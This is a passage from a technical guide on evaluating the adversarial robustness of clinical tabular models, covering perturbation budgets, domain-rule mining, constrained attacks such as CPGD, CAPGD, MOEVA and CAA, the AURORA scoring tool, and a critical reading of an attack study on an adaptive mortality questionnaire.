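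Some of the differences between people's first and second answers in these studies reflect real change, which would inflate the budget. *EQ Health and Wellbeing EQ-HWB* asked 300 people who had filled in a quality-of-life questionnaire twice whether anything had affected how they felt, and 195 reported no change. *Reliability of cancer screening questions from the National Health Interview Survey* excluded people who had gone for another screening test between the two surveys. Longer intervals make this problem worse, with 36 people excluded after one month and 94 after three. If the interval is very short, people may remember and repeat their first answers, which would make the budget too small.

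With such data a tester can write the budget directly. Suppose 200 patients who report no change answer a breathlessness question twice, and 150 give the same answer, 42 move one step and 8 move further. A limit of one step covers 96% of them. The same data show how many answers each person changed. If 19 in 20 patients changed at most six of twenty answers, the budget becomes

|x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ sⱼ for each question j, with at most 6 answers changed

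where sⱼ is the number of steps allowed on question j. Because an unchanged patient's answers drift both ways, a third limit, on the net number of steps, keeps the attack closer to what patients do. The typical difference calculated above for the PHQ-9 is a limit of this kind.

Test-retest figures don't measure how far patients will change their answers when they have something to gain. A patient who wants an earlier appointment can move from "never" to "always" on any question. A test of deliberate manipulation therefore needs its own budget, based on the motives and checks that the tester has listed for each input. Mixing this budget with the one for honest variation produces an attack success rate that doesn't accurately describe either group of patients.

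### Where rules come from and how to check them

Most rules about ranges, whole numbers and categories come from the data dictionary, which lists each input with its permitted values. Clinicians supply rules about which values can occur together. Software can also extract rules from past records. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' review, 14 of the studies that enforced explicit relations between inputs used relations written by hand, and five used relations extracted automatically.

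Sheatsley and colleagues used a mining algorithm that starts with every rule it can express and deletes each one that a real record breaks. Take two questions, "have you ever smoked?" and "do you smoke now?". They have four combinations of answers, so the algorithm starts with four rules, each of which bans one combination. It deletes three of them when the data include a lifelong non-smoker, a current smoker and a former smoker. The remaining rule correctly bans records that say a person smokes now but has never smoked. If the data contain no former smokers, however, the algorithm also bans their combination of answers. And if a clerk once recorded a current smoker as never having smoked, the algorithm deletes the one correct rule.

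Ben-Tov and colleagues allow for such slips by keeping a rule even if up to 1% of the records break it. In medical data, however, the records that break a rule may be accurate descriptions of real patients. Men account for only about 1% of breast cancers, so a mined rule that everyone with a breast tumour is female could be kept, and it would then reject every record of a man with the disease.

To check a set of rules, Ben-Tov and colleagues measure its completeness, the share of real records that pass every rule, using records that they kept out of the mining. They also measure its soundness. For this they take records that pass, alter them to break a rule known to be true, and count how many the mined rules now reject. On records of a bank's marketing calls, the two measures pulled against each other:

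| Mined rules | Real clients accepted | Rule-breaking records caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

They chose the set of 5,000, which still rejected more than 10% of real clients. They assumed that students are single and no older than 35, but even this hand-written rule was false for 0.2% of clients.

A hospital can count in the same way, though the percentages for bank clients don't indicate what it would find. *Electronic health record data quality variability across a multistate clinical research network* describes 8,112 rules run on real patient records at several sites. Fewer than 1% of patients at any site had a diagnosis that clashed with their age. At one site 8.6% had a procedure that clashed with their age, and at another 6.3% had a diagnosis that clashed with their recorded sex. Many of these patients were possible.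 For example, most of the clashes between age and diagnosis came from a mapping that tied the code for a fussy infant to the age of one year.

After counting the rejected patients, a clinician should therefore review a sample and decide, for each one, whether the rule is wrong, the record is wrong or the patient is unusual. Rejections are also worth counting separately for different groups. *Optimization of the Electronic Health Record for Research* reports that rules for height and weight data worked less well for people who were underweight or had obesity, for whom an accurate risk score may matter most. Even if each of 247 rules, the number in Liu's study of a mortality questionnaire, wrongly rejected only one patient in 1,000, and the errors were independent, the whole set would wrongly reject about 22% of patients.

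Testers should test erroneous records separately. The same article describes a hospital where more than 60,000 rules flagged over 800,000 discrepancies in 1.46 million charts, including prostate cancer in a patient recorded as female and impossible body temperatures. No patient could have such a temperature, but a model connected to those charts could receive it. The tester should check whether the system rejects such an entry or returns a score anyway.

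### Rules that are too loose or too tight

If the rules for realistic changes are too loose, a test will count successful attacks that nobody could carry out. On a phishing dataset, Ben-Tov and colleagues' attack fooled the model in 87.6% of cases while obeying rules mined with Sheatsley and colleagues' method. Sheatsley and colleagues' own attacks had reached 60%, so the rules gave less protection than those attacks suggested. But rules mined this way caught only 7.9% of the rule-breaking records in the bank data, so some of the successes may be web pages that nobody could build. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to build some, starting from 11 real phishing pages, and succeeded with about 55% at best. Adding their own mined rules brought no improvement over just changing as few inputs as possible, because the rules missed subtle relations between the links on a page. A clinical tester can do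 a similar check by asking a clinician what sort of patient would give the altered answers.

Tight rules hide real weaknesses, and they are harder to spot because they make the model look good. One of Liu's example rules requires anyone with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting lung disease, to have smoked or had exposure at work. People who have done neither can get it, for instance from an inherited condition or years of smoke from cooking fires. The rule also stops the attack from testing one of the most likely lies on the form, which is a patient with the disease denying that they have smoked. Another example rule caps systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two readings, at 140 for anyone under 60. Doctors commonly diagnose high blood pressure from 140 upward, so the rule excludes many younger patients with the condition, as well as false high readings from a badly fitted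 cuff. If a tester counts every rule-breaking record as a failed attack, each of these omissions improves the model's result.

When clinicians disagree about a rule, the tester can run the attack twice, once with rules loose enough to allow every realistic change and once with rules strict enough to allow only realistic changes. If the search is thorough, the true attack success rate lies between the two results. Results of 40% and 45% would mean that the disagreement has little effect on the measured rate. Results of 5% and 60% would mean that the measured rate depends more on the choice of rules than on the model.

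## Searching for the worst realistic change

After deciding which changes are realistic, a tester has to find the one that moves a patient's score furthest in the harmful direction. Most of the algorithms for this come from research on images, and an invented referral tool shows what goes wrong when a tester applies them to a form. The tool uses the patient's age, self-rated health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), difficulty in walking from 0 (none) to 4, and yes/no answers about smoking and diabetes:

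z = −7.1 + 0.06·age + 0.5·(health − 1) + 0.4·walking + 0.6·smoked + 0.5·diabetes

The tool converts z into a risk as other logistic regression models do, and refers anyone whose risk is at least 10%. A man of 62 rates his health 3 and his walking difficulty 1, has smoked, and doesn't have diabetes. His z is −1.38 and his risk is 20.1%, so the tool refers him. The tester wants to know whether a small change in his answers could stop the tool from referring him.

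### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned their explanation of adversarial examples into an attack called the fast gradient sign method. It needs a loss, which is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct one. For a patient who should be referred, the usual loss is −ln(risk). The attack calculates the gradient, meaning how fast the loss rises as each input increases, and keeps only its sign. It then moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

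x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(h(x), y))

Here h(x) is the predicted risk, y is the correct outcome and ℓ is the loss. In the referral tool, the gradient for each input is −(1 − risk) times its weight. All the weights are positive, so every gradient is negative and the attack lowers every input.

Suppose the tester rescales each input to run from −1 to 1 and sets ε to 0.2, which is a tenth of the range. Ages run from 18 to 85, so the man's age falls by 6.7 years.

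| Input | True record | After the sign attack | With age and smoking fixed and answers rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 62 | 55.3 | 62 |
| Health | 3 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Walking difficulty | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Smoked | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Risk | 20.1% | 9.5% | 20.1% |

The attack appears to flip the decision, but nobody can submit "smoked 0.9". If the tester only resets diabetes to 0, the risk is 9.96%, still just below the threshold. Once the tester also fixes age and smoking and rounds the other answers, none of the attack's changes remain.

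Both results are misleading, because the first is a flip that no patient could cause and the second makes an unstable decision look stable. On this scale, one step on a five-point answer is 0.5 and a switch from yes to no is 2, so an ε of 0.2 is too small to reach even the next possible answer.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

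xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(h(xᵗ), y)) )

The step length is α, and Π projects the record back into the perturbation budget whenever a step takes it outside. Repeating the step helps against neural networks, where the best direction can change between steps. In the referral tool the signs never change, so PGD ends at the same record as the one-step attack, with the same impossible answers.

### Trying every permitted answer set

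For a short form, the tester can skip the gradient and list the answers. If age, smoking and diabetes stay fixed, and the health and walking answers may each move by one step, there are nine possible records:

| | Walking 0 | Walking 1 | Walking 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Health 2** | 9.3% | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| **Health 3** | 14.4% | 20.1% | 27.3% |
| **Health 4** | 21.8% | 29.3% | 38.2% |

Changing the health answer by one step lowers the risk to 13.2%, and also changing the walking answer by one step lowers it to 9.3%, which flips the decision. The sign attack did not find this flip because the attack moved both answers by less than half a step.

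The list can also show that no permitted change flips the decision. If the tester allows only one answer to change, no permitted record falls below 13.2%, so this patient keeps his referral. A search that finds no flip can't prove this, because it may have missed one.

The result still depends on which inputs the test holds fixed. Fixing the smoking answer makes sense in a test of honest variation, but a patient may lie and deny having smoked. That lie alone would lower his predicted risk to 12.1%, and changing his health answer by one step as well would lower it to 7.7%.

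The number of records to check grows quickly with the length of the form. If up to six of twenty answers can each move one step in the harmful direction, there are 60,460 records per patient. If each answer can move either way, there are up to about 3.1 million. A computer can easily calculate a simple score that many times, but a language model that takes one second per record would need about 17 hours for the smaller list. If the score is a weighted sum and no rule links the answers, the tester can instead work out how far each permitted step would move the score and pick the six largest effects.

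Measurements can go on the list too, at the precision staff use to record them. If a blood pressure reading is recorded in whole units and can be wrong by up to 10 either way, it has 21 possible values, which makes the list 21 times as long. A tester should list every permitted record when the total is manageable, and use a search otherwise.

### Adding the rules to a gradient search

Hospital records can have hundreds of inputs, too many to list every possible change. Simonetto and colleagues (2021) tried ordinary PGD on a neural network that detects botnets (networks of hijacked computers). PGD fooled the network in 100% of cases, but every altered record broke a domain constraint. They then used mathematical software to look for a valid record near each altered one. This also failed every time, because either the corrected record no longer fooled the network or the software found no solution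 within the budget.

Their constrained version, CPGD, takes the rules into account at every step by turning each one into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows as the record gets further from obeying it.

| Rule | Penalty | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) | A walking score of 4.3, where the maximum is 4, costs 0.3 |
| a = b | \|a − b\| | A body mass index of 31, where weight and height give 29, costs 2 |
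| a is one of several values | Distance to the nearest value | "Smoked 0.9" costs 0.1 |
| Two rules must both hold | Sum of their penalties | The first two errors together cost 2.3 |
| Either of two rules must hold | The smaller penalty | If one of the two holds, the cost is 0 |

The attack then maximises the loss minus the penalties:

L(x′) = ℓ(h(x′), y) − Σ penalty(x′, ω), summed over every rule ω in Ω

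xᵏ⁺¹ = R( Π( xᵏ + ηₖ · sign(∇L(xᵏ)) ) )

The step length is ηₖ. The program sets the gradient to zero for inputs that the attacker cannot change. The repair function R then corrects some of the remaining violations. For example, it can recalculate body mass index from the new weight and height. Simonetto and colleagues say in their 2023 preprint that R can repair only rules that set one input equal to a formula, and that repairing inequalities is an open problem.

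Their repair also rounds whole-number answers back towards the original value. If an attack moved the man's health answer from 3 to 2.4, the repair would return it to 3. An attack must therefore move that answer a full step to change it, which requires an ε of at least 0.5 on the −1 to 1 scale.

CaFA, the attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues, repairs records differently. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) explains that CaFA first changes each input in a way that suits its type. It then uses a logic solver to check the record against the mined rules. If the record breaks any, CaFA lets certain inputs change to find a version that obeys them all.

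Penalties don't guarantee a valid record, because breaking a rule slightly may raise the loss by more than the penalty. CPGD's changes obeyed the rules and stayed within the budget for 61.7% of loan applications and fooled the neural network for 22.0%, but did both for only 9.9%. They never did both on the botnet data.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack*, published in 2024, introduced a stronger version called CAPGD. It runs from two starting points, the original record and a random one within the budget. Its first step length is 2ε, and it reviews progress at set checkpoints. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised L, or if the best value has stopped improving. Each move also keeps some of the direction of the previous one, which is known as momentum:

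zᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + ηₖ · ∇L(xᵏ) )

xᵏ⁺¹ = R( Π( xᵏ + 0.75·(zᵏ⁺¹ − xᵏ) + 0.25·(xᵏ − xᵏ⁻¹) ) )

In these two lines, z is an intermediate record, unrelated to the score z. The changes made the attack much more effective. TabTransformer, a network that detects phishing pages, recognised 93.6% of them before any attack, 91.9% under CPGD and 10.9% under CAPGD.

CPGD's step lengths may partly explain why it looked so weak. With the published settings, each of its ten steps is a tenth as long as the one before. If ηₖ is the distance moved at each step, the whole search covers only about 11% of its budget. But the 2023 preprint gives the same schedule and reports that CPGD cut the share of pages the network recognised from the same 93.6% to 21.8%. The programs behind the two results probably differed in some way that the formulas don't show. Before trusting a low attack success rate, a tester should run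 the attack on a model with a known flip, such as the referral tool, and check that it finds the flip.

### Evolutionary search

MOEVA, also from the 2021 paper, doesn't use gradients. It breeds altered records and keeps the best, judging them by three quantities that it tries to make small:

g₁ = h(x′), the model's score

g₂ = d(x, x′), the distance from the original record

g₃ = Σ penalty(x′, ω), the total penalty for broken rules

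An altered record succeeds if g₁ is below the decision threshold, g₂ is at most ε, and g₃ is zero. The search starts from identical copies of the original record, which already satisfies every rule. In each generation, it combines parts of two records, makes random changes to the inputs that the attacker controls, and selects which records to keep. It can keep both a record with a low score and a record that breaks fewer rules, because neither is better on all three measures.

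The referral tool shows why combining records helps. One altered record may have the lower health answer and a risk of 13.2%, while another has the lower walking answer and a risk of 14.4%. A record that combines the two lower answers has a risk of 9.3%, and the tool no longer refers the man.

MOEVA found changes that satisfied the rules and made the neural networks misclassify 97.5% of the loan cases and 100% of the botnet cases. It also works on random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no useful gradient. It succeeded against them in 41.5% of loan cases, 39.3% of malware cases, 31.9% of phishing cases and 5.4% of botnet cases. Its drawback is that it takes a lot of computation, since running 100 generations of 100 new records each requires about 10,000 model outputs per case.

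### The combined attack

Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) combines a fast search, CAPGD, with a slower one, MOEVA. It sets aside the cases that the model already gets wrong, runs CAPGD on the rest, and runs MOEVA only on those that CAPGD failed to flip. This made CAA up to five times as fast as MOEVA alone.

The 2024 study tested CAA on loan applications, phishing pages, botnet traffic and the survival of patients in intensive care, using five types of neural network for each. The medical dataset, WiDS, has 186 inputs and 30 rules. The goal was to make the networks predict that patients who had died would survive. The table shows the share of these patients whom each network classified correctly. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows the share of correct predictions that CAA overturned.

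| Network | Before the attack | After CAPGD | After MOEVA | After CAA | Attack success rate of CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 75.5% | 48.0% | 59.2% | 45.9% | 39% |
| RLN | 77.5% | 61.8% | 67.7% | 60.9% | 21% |
| VIME | 72.3% | 51.4% | 59.4% | 50.3% | 30% |
| STG | 77.6% | 65.1% | 68.8% | 63.8% | 18% |
| TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 93% |

TabNet recognised the most deaths before the attack and by far the fewest afterwards, so a hospital that chose a network on ordinary performance alone would have picked the most fragile one. It's less clear how much this matters in practice, because patients in intensive care don't enter their own blood results.

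Results on the other datasets varied just as much. On loan applications, CAA overturned all of RLN's correct predictions but only 19% of STG's. On botnet traffic, CAPGD failed against all five networks, but MOEVA overturned all of TabNet's correct predictions. Testing with gradient attacks alone would have made TabNet look completely robust.

A search can also stop too early. In the 2023 preprint, RLN recognised 94.0% of botnet traffic after MOEVA had used 10,000 model outputs per case, but only 1.0% after 40,000. TabTransformer stayed at 95.3% throughout. If a test finds few flips, it's worth repeating with a longer search.

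CAA became a standard tool for later comparisons. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) used it to evaluate more than 200 models in finance, healthcare and security.

### Whether rules make a model safer or only harder to attack

If an attack ignores the rules and the tester then discards the invalid records, few successes may remain. This may be because the model is robust against realistic changes or because the attack searched in the wrong places. In a 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues ran CAA with and without knowledge of the rules, counting invalid records as failures in both cases, which helps distinguish these explanations. The attack success rates below are calculated from the published accuracies.

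| Data | Network | Search without the rules | Search with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | RLN | 20% | over 99% |
| Loan applications | TabTransformer | 5% | 81% |
| Loan applications | VIME | 2% | 90% |
| Botnet traffic | RLN | 0.4% | 4% |
| Botnet traffic | TabTransformer | 0% | 0% |
| Botnet traffic | VIME | 0.1% | 57% |
| Phishing pages | RLN | 76% | 87% |
| Phishing pages | TabTransformer | 86% | 91% |
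| Phishing pages | VIME | 46% | 47% |

The networks looked fairly safe on loan applications only because the search didn't include the rules that valid applications must follow. One is a formula that ties the monthly instalment to the loan's amount, interest rate and length, so an attack that changes these inputs separately will almost always break it. The phishing data have 14 fairly simple rules, and adding them to the search helped much less.

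*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap on the same loan data. Its tests used the same model, attack and budget, and differed only in how they handled the rules. Discarding invalid records after the attack left an average of 3.7 valid flips. Correcting each record during the attack, and changing only inputs that a borrower controls, produced an average of 2,832.3. The paper concludes that robustness depends on the test procedure as well as the model.

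Earlier evidence also suggests that rules alone offer limited protection. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues could still produce adversarial examples while controlling as few as five randomly chosen inputs. Their later study found rules more protective, but it used weaker attacks than CaFA.

Limits on who can change an input seem to protect a model more than rules about valid records do. On a dataset of online payments, Zeng and colleagues found that correcting records during the attack increased the number of valid flips, while freezing the inputs outside the attacker's control suppressed them. Similarly, requiring whole-number answers in the referral tool doesn't prevent the flip, but the man would keep his referral if a nurse measured his walking, so that only his health answer could move by a step.

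Nearly all of these comparisons come from finance and computer security. Questionnaires usually have fewer formulas connecting their inputs than loan applications do, so the gap may be smaller. But the example shows that rounding alone can hide a flip.

Some recent studies still leave the rules out. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested large pre-trained models on network traffic and assumed the attacker could change every input. It acknowledges that its largest budgets may be unrealistic and recommends enforcing the rules in future work. It also advises testers to report the effects of deliberate attacks and ordinary noise separately.

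### AURORA and the penalty for invalid records

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, describe AURORA, an open-source tool that runs several attacks and gives a model a robustness score from 0 to 100. AURORA keeps invalid records but gives them less weight. It measures how far each altered record is from the original and compares this distance with a threshold:

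T = 2C + Σ |median(Xⱼ)|

C is the number of categorical inputs, such as smoking status. It is multiplied by 2 because switching from one category to another changes two stored columns. The sum covers the typical size of each numerical input. If the distance exceeds T, AURORA increases it further for every invalid entry, by T/10 times the number of categorical inputs. It then uses the excess over the threshold, x, to set the weight:

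- weight = 1, if x = 0
- weight = 1 − 0.9x/T, if x is between 0 and T
- weight = T / (20(x − T/2)), if x is greater than T

A record with an excess equal to T therefore counts as a tenth of a success, and a record with a much larger excess counts for almost nothing.

Silva and colleagues tested AURORA on network intrusion data rather than clinical data. Their model used decision trees and four inputs to classify 1,000 network connections. An attack called HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the classifications when its changes didn't have to obey the rules, but the altered records were typically 147 from the originals, far above the threshold of about 4. The weighting cut its success rate to 0.12%. When the program corrected the altered records to obey the rules, the success rate was 42.9%, and the weighting didn't reduce it.

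The overall score is 100 minus the average of three percentages: the weighted success rate of attacks that aim for a particular wrong class, the weighted share of classifications that changed, and the relative loss of accuracy. AURORA reports this score for an average over all attacks and for the strongest ones.

| Attacks used | Score for the average attack | Score for the strongest attacks |
|---|---|---|
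| Attacks that followed the rules | 65 | 13 |
| Attacks that ignored the rules | 83 | 73 |

The model scored much better against the unrealistic attacks because AURORA gave most of their successes almost no weight. Silva and colleagues warn that a user could misjudge a model by testing it with unsuitable attacks. Weighting removes false alarms but can't reveal realistic changes that an attack never tried.

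Another weakness of the average score is that it includes ZOO, an attack that changed no classifications and so raised the average. Someone who wants to mislead a clinical model needs only one method that works, so the score for the strongest attacks is more informative.

AURORA would also need changes before it could test a questionnaire properly. It penalizes invalid entries only when the record's distance from the original is already above the threshold, so an impossible answer such as "smoked 0.9" can keep its full weight if the record is otherwise close to the original. Silva and colleagues leave rules involving several inputs for future work, so a body mass index that didn't match the patient's weight could go unpenalized.

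### When the tester can see only the model's outputs

A hospital may have to test a tool whose supplier won't reveal how it works. Some models also have no useful gradient, even when the tester has the full program. A decision-tree model's score, for example, stays the same over a range of input values and then jumps, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. Zeng and colleagues therefore don't count a gradient attack's failure against a tree model as evidence of robustness. ZOO, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, probably failed in the AURORA study for the same reason.

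Listing every permitted record requires only the tool's outputs, so it remains the best choice for a short form. When there are too many records to list, MOEVA works if the tool returns a risk. If the tool returns only a decision, the tester needs an attack that works from decisions alone. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that limits on the number of requests, slow responses and systems that detect attacks can restrict this kind of search. A tester can ask the supplier to lift those limits, since the aim is to find the worst case, not to imitate an outsider.

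In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) propose an attack that uses only the model's decisions. It tries larger and larger valid changes until the decision flips, then repeatedly halves the gap between the last record that didn't flip the decision and the first that did. Finally, it moves inputs back towards their original values one at a time, keeping each move only if the decision stays flipped. Its reported success rates are consistently above 90%. The attack also ranks inputs by their estimated influence on the model. Estimating this usually takes many queries too, and a tester should include them in the total.

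Halving the gap helps little on a five-point scale, but the last stage suits questionnaires well. Suppose the man reports excellent health, no difficulty in walking and no smoking, which gives a risk of 3.3% and no referral. Restoring his smoking answer raises the risk to 5.8%, and moving his health answer back to 2 raises it to 9.3%, still without a referral. Any further correction brings the referral back, so the tester has found the same two-step flip as in the full list. If the tester had restored his health answer first, the search would have ended with a different flip, in which he denies smoking and understates his walking difficulty. Restoring the answers in several different orders can therefore reveal more than one weakness.

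Another option is to train a substitute model on similar patients, attack it with full access, and try the resulting altered records on the real tool. In Simonetto and colleagues' 2023 preprint, this worked against ordinary loan and phishing models even when the substitute was trained on separate data from the same source. It failed against every botnet model, including VIME, although a direct attack had overturned 57% of VIME's correct predictions. A failed substitute attack is therefore only weak evidence that the real tool is robust.

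## Reading a reported attack rate, with the study of a mortality questionnaire

Liu attacked a questionnaire that predicts whether a person will die within four years, and reported average attack success rates from 33% to 65% and a 97.6% success rate in generating "clinically plausible" altered records. These results don't show that a few believable lies would change the prediction for a third to two thirds of patients. Liu published enough detail to show why, and the same checks work on other studies.

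### A questionnaire that chooses its own questions

The target was AdaptiveFS, an adaptive questionnaire that Shaham, Zahavy and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Ask Medical Questions using Reinforcement Learning*, built from the answers of about 269,000 adults to a US health survey. They treated the interview as a decision process, in which a program repeatedly looks at its current state, takes an action and receives a reward. With d possible questions, the state is a list of 2d numbers:

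s = [x₁, …, x_d, m₁, …, m_d]

Each x is an answer, stored as 0 until the program asks for it. Each m is 1 if the program has asked that question and 0 if it hasn't. This second half, the mask, is needed because a stored 0 could otherwise mean either "no" or "not asked yet". At the start, the program has only the person's age, sex and race. At each step, it can ask one of the d questions or stop and guess.

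The program uses two neural networks. The question-choosing network estimates the total reward that will follow each possible action, and the program takes the action with the highest estimate. The guessing network turns the state into a score from 0 to 1 for death within four years. During training, the reward for a guess was the probability that the guessing network had given to the actual outcome, so the question-choosing network learned to give higher estimates to questions that improve the guess.

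Shaham and colleagues printed some of the resulting interviews. In two of them, the first question was the same and the later ones differed:

| | Woman of 61 | Man of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Liver condition in the past year: no | Liver condition in the past year: yes |
| 2 | Poor health: no | Excellent health: no |
| 3 | Difficulty going out: none | Away from work last week: yes |
| 4 | Ever had cancer: no | Very good health: no |
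| 5 | Vigorous exercise: twice a week | Home care in the past year: no |
| Score | 0.133 | 0.758 |
| Four years later | Alive | Dead |

The score is not the person's real risk. Fewer than 5% of the people surveyed died within four years, but Shaham and colleagues trained the program on roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivals so that it would not ignore the deaths. If the score is accurate for that balanced mixture, and 4.5% of people really die, the conversion is

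real odds of death = score / (1 − score) × 0.045 / 0.955

A score of 0.5, above which the program predicts death, then means a real risk of about 4.5%. The man's 0.758 means about 13%.

### The test and its results

Liu rebuilt AdaptiveFS with 182,630 records from the same survey. He trained it on data from 2005 to 2009 and tested it on data from 2010 and 2011. The rebuilt model used up to eight questions per person, 4.2 on average. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, was 0.86. Shaham and colleagues had reached 0.865 with ten inputs, so the copy seems to have worked about as well as the original.

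The program chose from 50 inputs. Liu rescaled them to run from −1 to 1, selected 1,000 people whose outcome the program had predicted correctly, and ran six white-box attacks with changes limited to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0. Three attacks step along the sign of the gradient: the fast gradient sign method; the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats that method in small steps; and projected gradient descent (PGD). DeepFool and the Carlini & Wagner attack search for the smallest change that flips the decision. AutoAttack combines several attacks. Software then checked the altered records against 247 medical rules and corrected any violations.

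| Attack | Average success rate | Lowest | Highest | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 33.1% | 18.4% | 57.4% | 0.905 |
| BIM | 40.2% | 21.8% | 66.6% | 0.877 |
| PGD | 44.6% | 23.2% | 71.8% | 0.846 |
| DeepFool | 48.8% | 27.9% | 79.1% | 0.885 |
| Carlini & Wagner | 53.9% | 27.8% | 85.2% | 0.902 |
| AutoAttack | 64.7% | 36.5% | 91.1% | 0.892 |

Several of these choices were good. Testing on later years is closer to real use than testing on a random split. Attacking only correct predictions prevents the program's ordinary errors from inflating the rate, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines the rate in the same way. Liu also printed the full list of inputs, which makes most of the checks below possible.

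### What the 97.6% counts

The study tested six attacks at seven budgets, making 42 configurations with up to 1,000 people in each. In 41 configurations (97.6%), the altered records passed a check on physiological bounds. The 97.6% is a share of configurations, not patients, and covers only that check. The altered records kept the expected correlations between inputs in 35 configurations (83.3%) and complied fully after repairs in 40 (95.2%).

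The rules may be the reason for counting this way, since some of them require the correlation between two inputs to stay close to its expected value. A correlation describes a group of people, so it can't be calculated from one patient's record. A group of 1,000 altered records can keep all its usual correlations and still include records of people who could not exist.

No clinician looked at the altered records, so "plausible" means only that they passed the software's check, which can be lenient. In one of Liu's examples, an attack lowered a 25-year-old's body mass index from 35 to 18. The software flagged the change as implausible and corrected the new value to 22.5. For someone 1.75 m tall, that is still a drop from 107 kg to 69 kg.

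### What each budget allows

Liu's appendix gives ranges of 18 to 85 for age and 15 to 45 for body mass index, which is enough to convert the budgets into ordinary units:

| Budget | Change in age | Change in body mass index | Movement from "no" towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 years | 1.5 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 10 years | 4.5 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 17 years | 7.5 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 27 years | 12 | 40% |
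| 1.0 | 34 years | 15 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 50 years | 22.5 | 75% |
| 2.0 | 67 years | 30 | 100% |

Liu describes budgets of 0.1 to 0.3 as minor measurement errors or natural variation, but budgets in this range can change an age by ten years, and few people misstate their age by that much. At 2.0, an 18-year-old can become 85. Liu acknowledges that staff could easily spot such changes and included them to simulate extreme cases, but they still count towards the averages. For AutoAttack, leaving out 2.0 lowers the average from 64.7% to 60.3%. The lower average still includes changes of 50 years, and it too depends on which seven budgets Liu chose.

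An appendix section discusses whether a budget of 2.0 is medically plausible, but its examples use budgets of 0.3 to 0.5, so they don't settle the question. One example raises a patient's age from 45 to 55, which Liu describes as realistic ageing or measurement uncertainty. If the patient has aged ten years, their risk of death has also risen, so a changed prediction may be correct.

The same budget also limits different things in different attacks. For the fast gradient sign method and BIM, a budget of 2.0 limits the change to each input separately, so every input can move across its whole range. For DeepFool and the Carlini & Wagner attack, it limits the straight-line distance over all inputs, so switching one yes/no answer uses it up.

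An attacker who may change everything on the form can copy the answers of a real person with the opposite prediction, so the attack success rate should be close to 100%. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend this check in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, and Liu cites their guidance. The fast gradient sign method reached at most 57.4% and BIM 66.6%. Unless the rules blocked the copied forms, both methods missed many changes that would have flipped the prediction. A high rate with this much freedom would show only that the program gives different people different predictions.

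Average success rates can also mislead when they cover different sets of attacks. Liu found that attacks from the ART software library succeeded more often (48.5%) than those from the Foolbox library (43.8%), but only the ART average includes AutoAttack. Without it, the ART average falls to 45.3%, and most of the difference disappears.

### Whether a person could give the altered answers

Most of the 50 inputs are yes/no columns, which Liu stored as −1 and 1. As in the referral tool, only a change of 2.0 switches an answer, and a smaller change produces a value that is neither yes nor no. If the software rounded each input to the nearest real answer, budgets below 1.0 would change no yes/no answers, while sign attacks with budgets above 1.0 could switch them all. The success rate would therefore jump at around 1.0. Liu instead reports that the success rate of the fast gradient sign method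 rose in an almost straight line, which suggests that the software did not round.

The average sizes of the changes support the same conclusion. Switching one answer is a change of size 2, but the averages in the results table are about 0.9. AutoAttack succeeded in 64.7% of cases on average, with an average size of 0.892, so at most 44.6% of its records can have contained a fully switched answer, even if all the other records were unchanged. In at least 20% of cases, it must therefore have flipped the prediction by changing only numbers such as age, or by submitting answers that don't exist. This calculation assumes that Liu averaged the sizes over all the cases, on the −1 to 1 scale.

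Even that assumption is uncertain, because the reported sizes look too small for some of the attacks. A sign attack moves every input it can by the whole budget, so moving n inputs gives a straight-line size of the budget times √n. Liu's seven budgets average 0.886, and a typical guess uses about seven inputs: age, sex, race and four answers. Even if half of those inputs could not move because they were already at the end of their range, the average size should be about 1.7, but Liu reports 0.905. The repairs may have undone many of the changes, or Liu may have measured them differently.

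The altered answers can also contradict each other. The 50 inputs come from only about 41 questions, and four of the inputs record the same question about general health. None of the rules Liu publishes forbids a record in which someone's health is both excellent and poor.

### What one real answer does to the score

Two interviews that Shaham and colleagues printed give a rough idea of how much a realistic change can affect a score. The program asked two women, aged 54 and 55 and of the same recorded race, the same six questions. They gave the same answers to five, but on the sixth, the 55-year-old said that she had no liver condition and the 54-year-old did not say this. Their scores were 0.282 and 0.468, a difference of about 0.8 in z, the total that a model converts into a probability.

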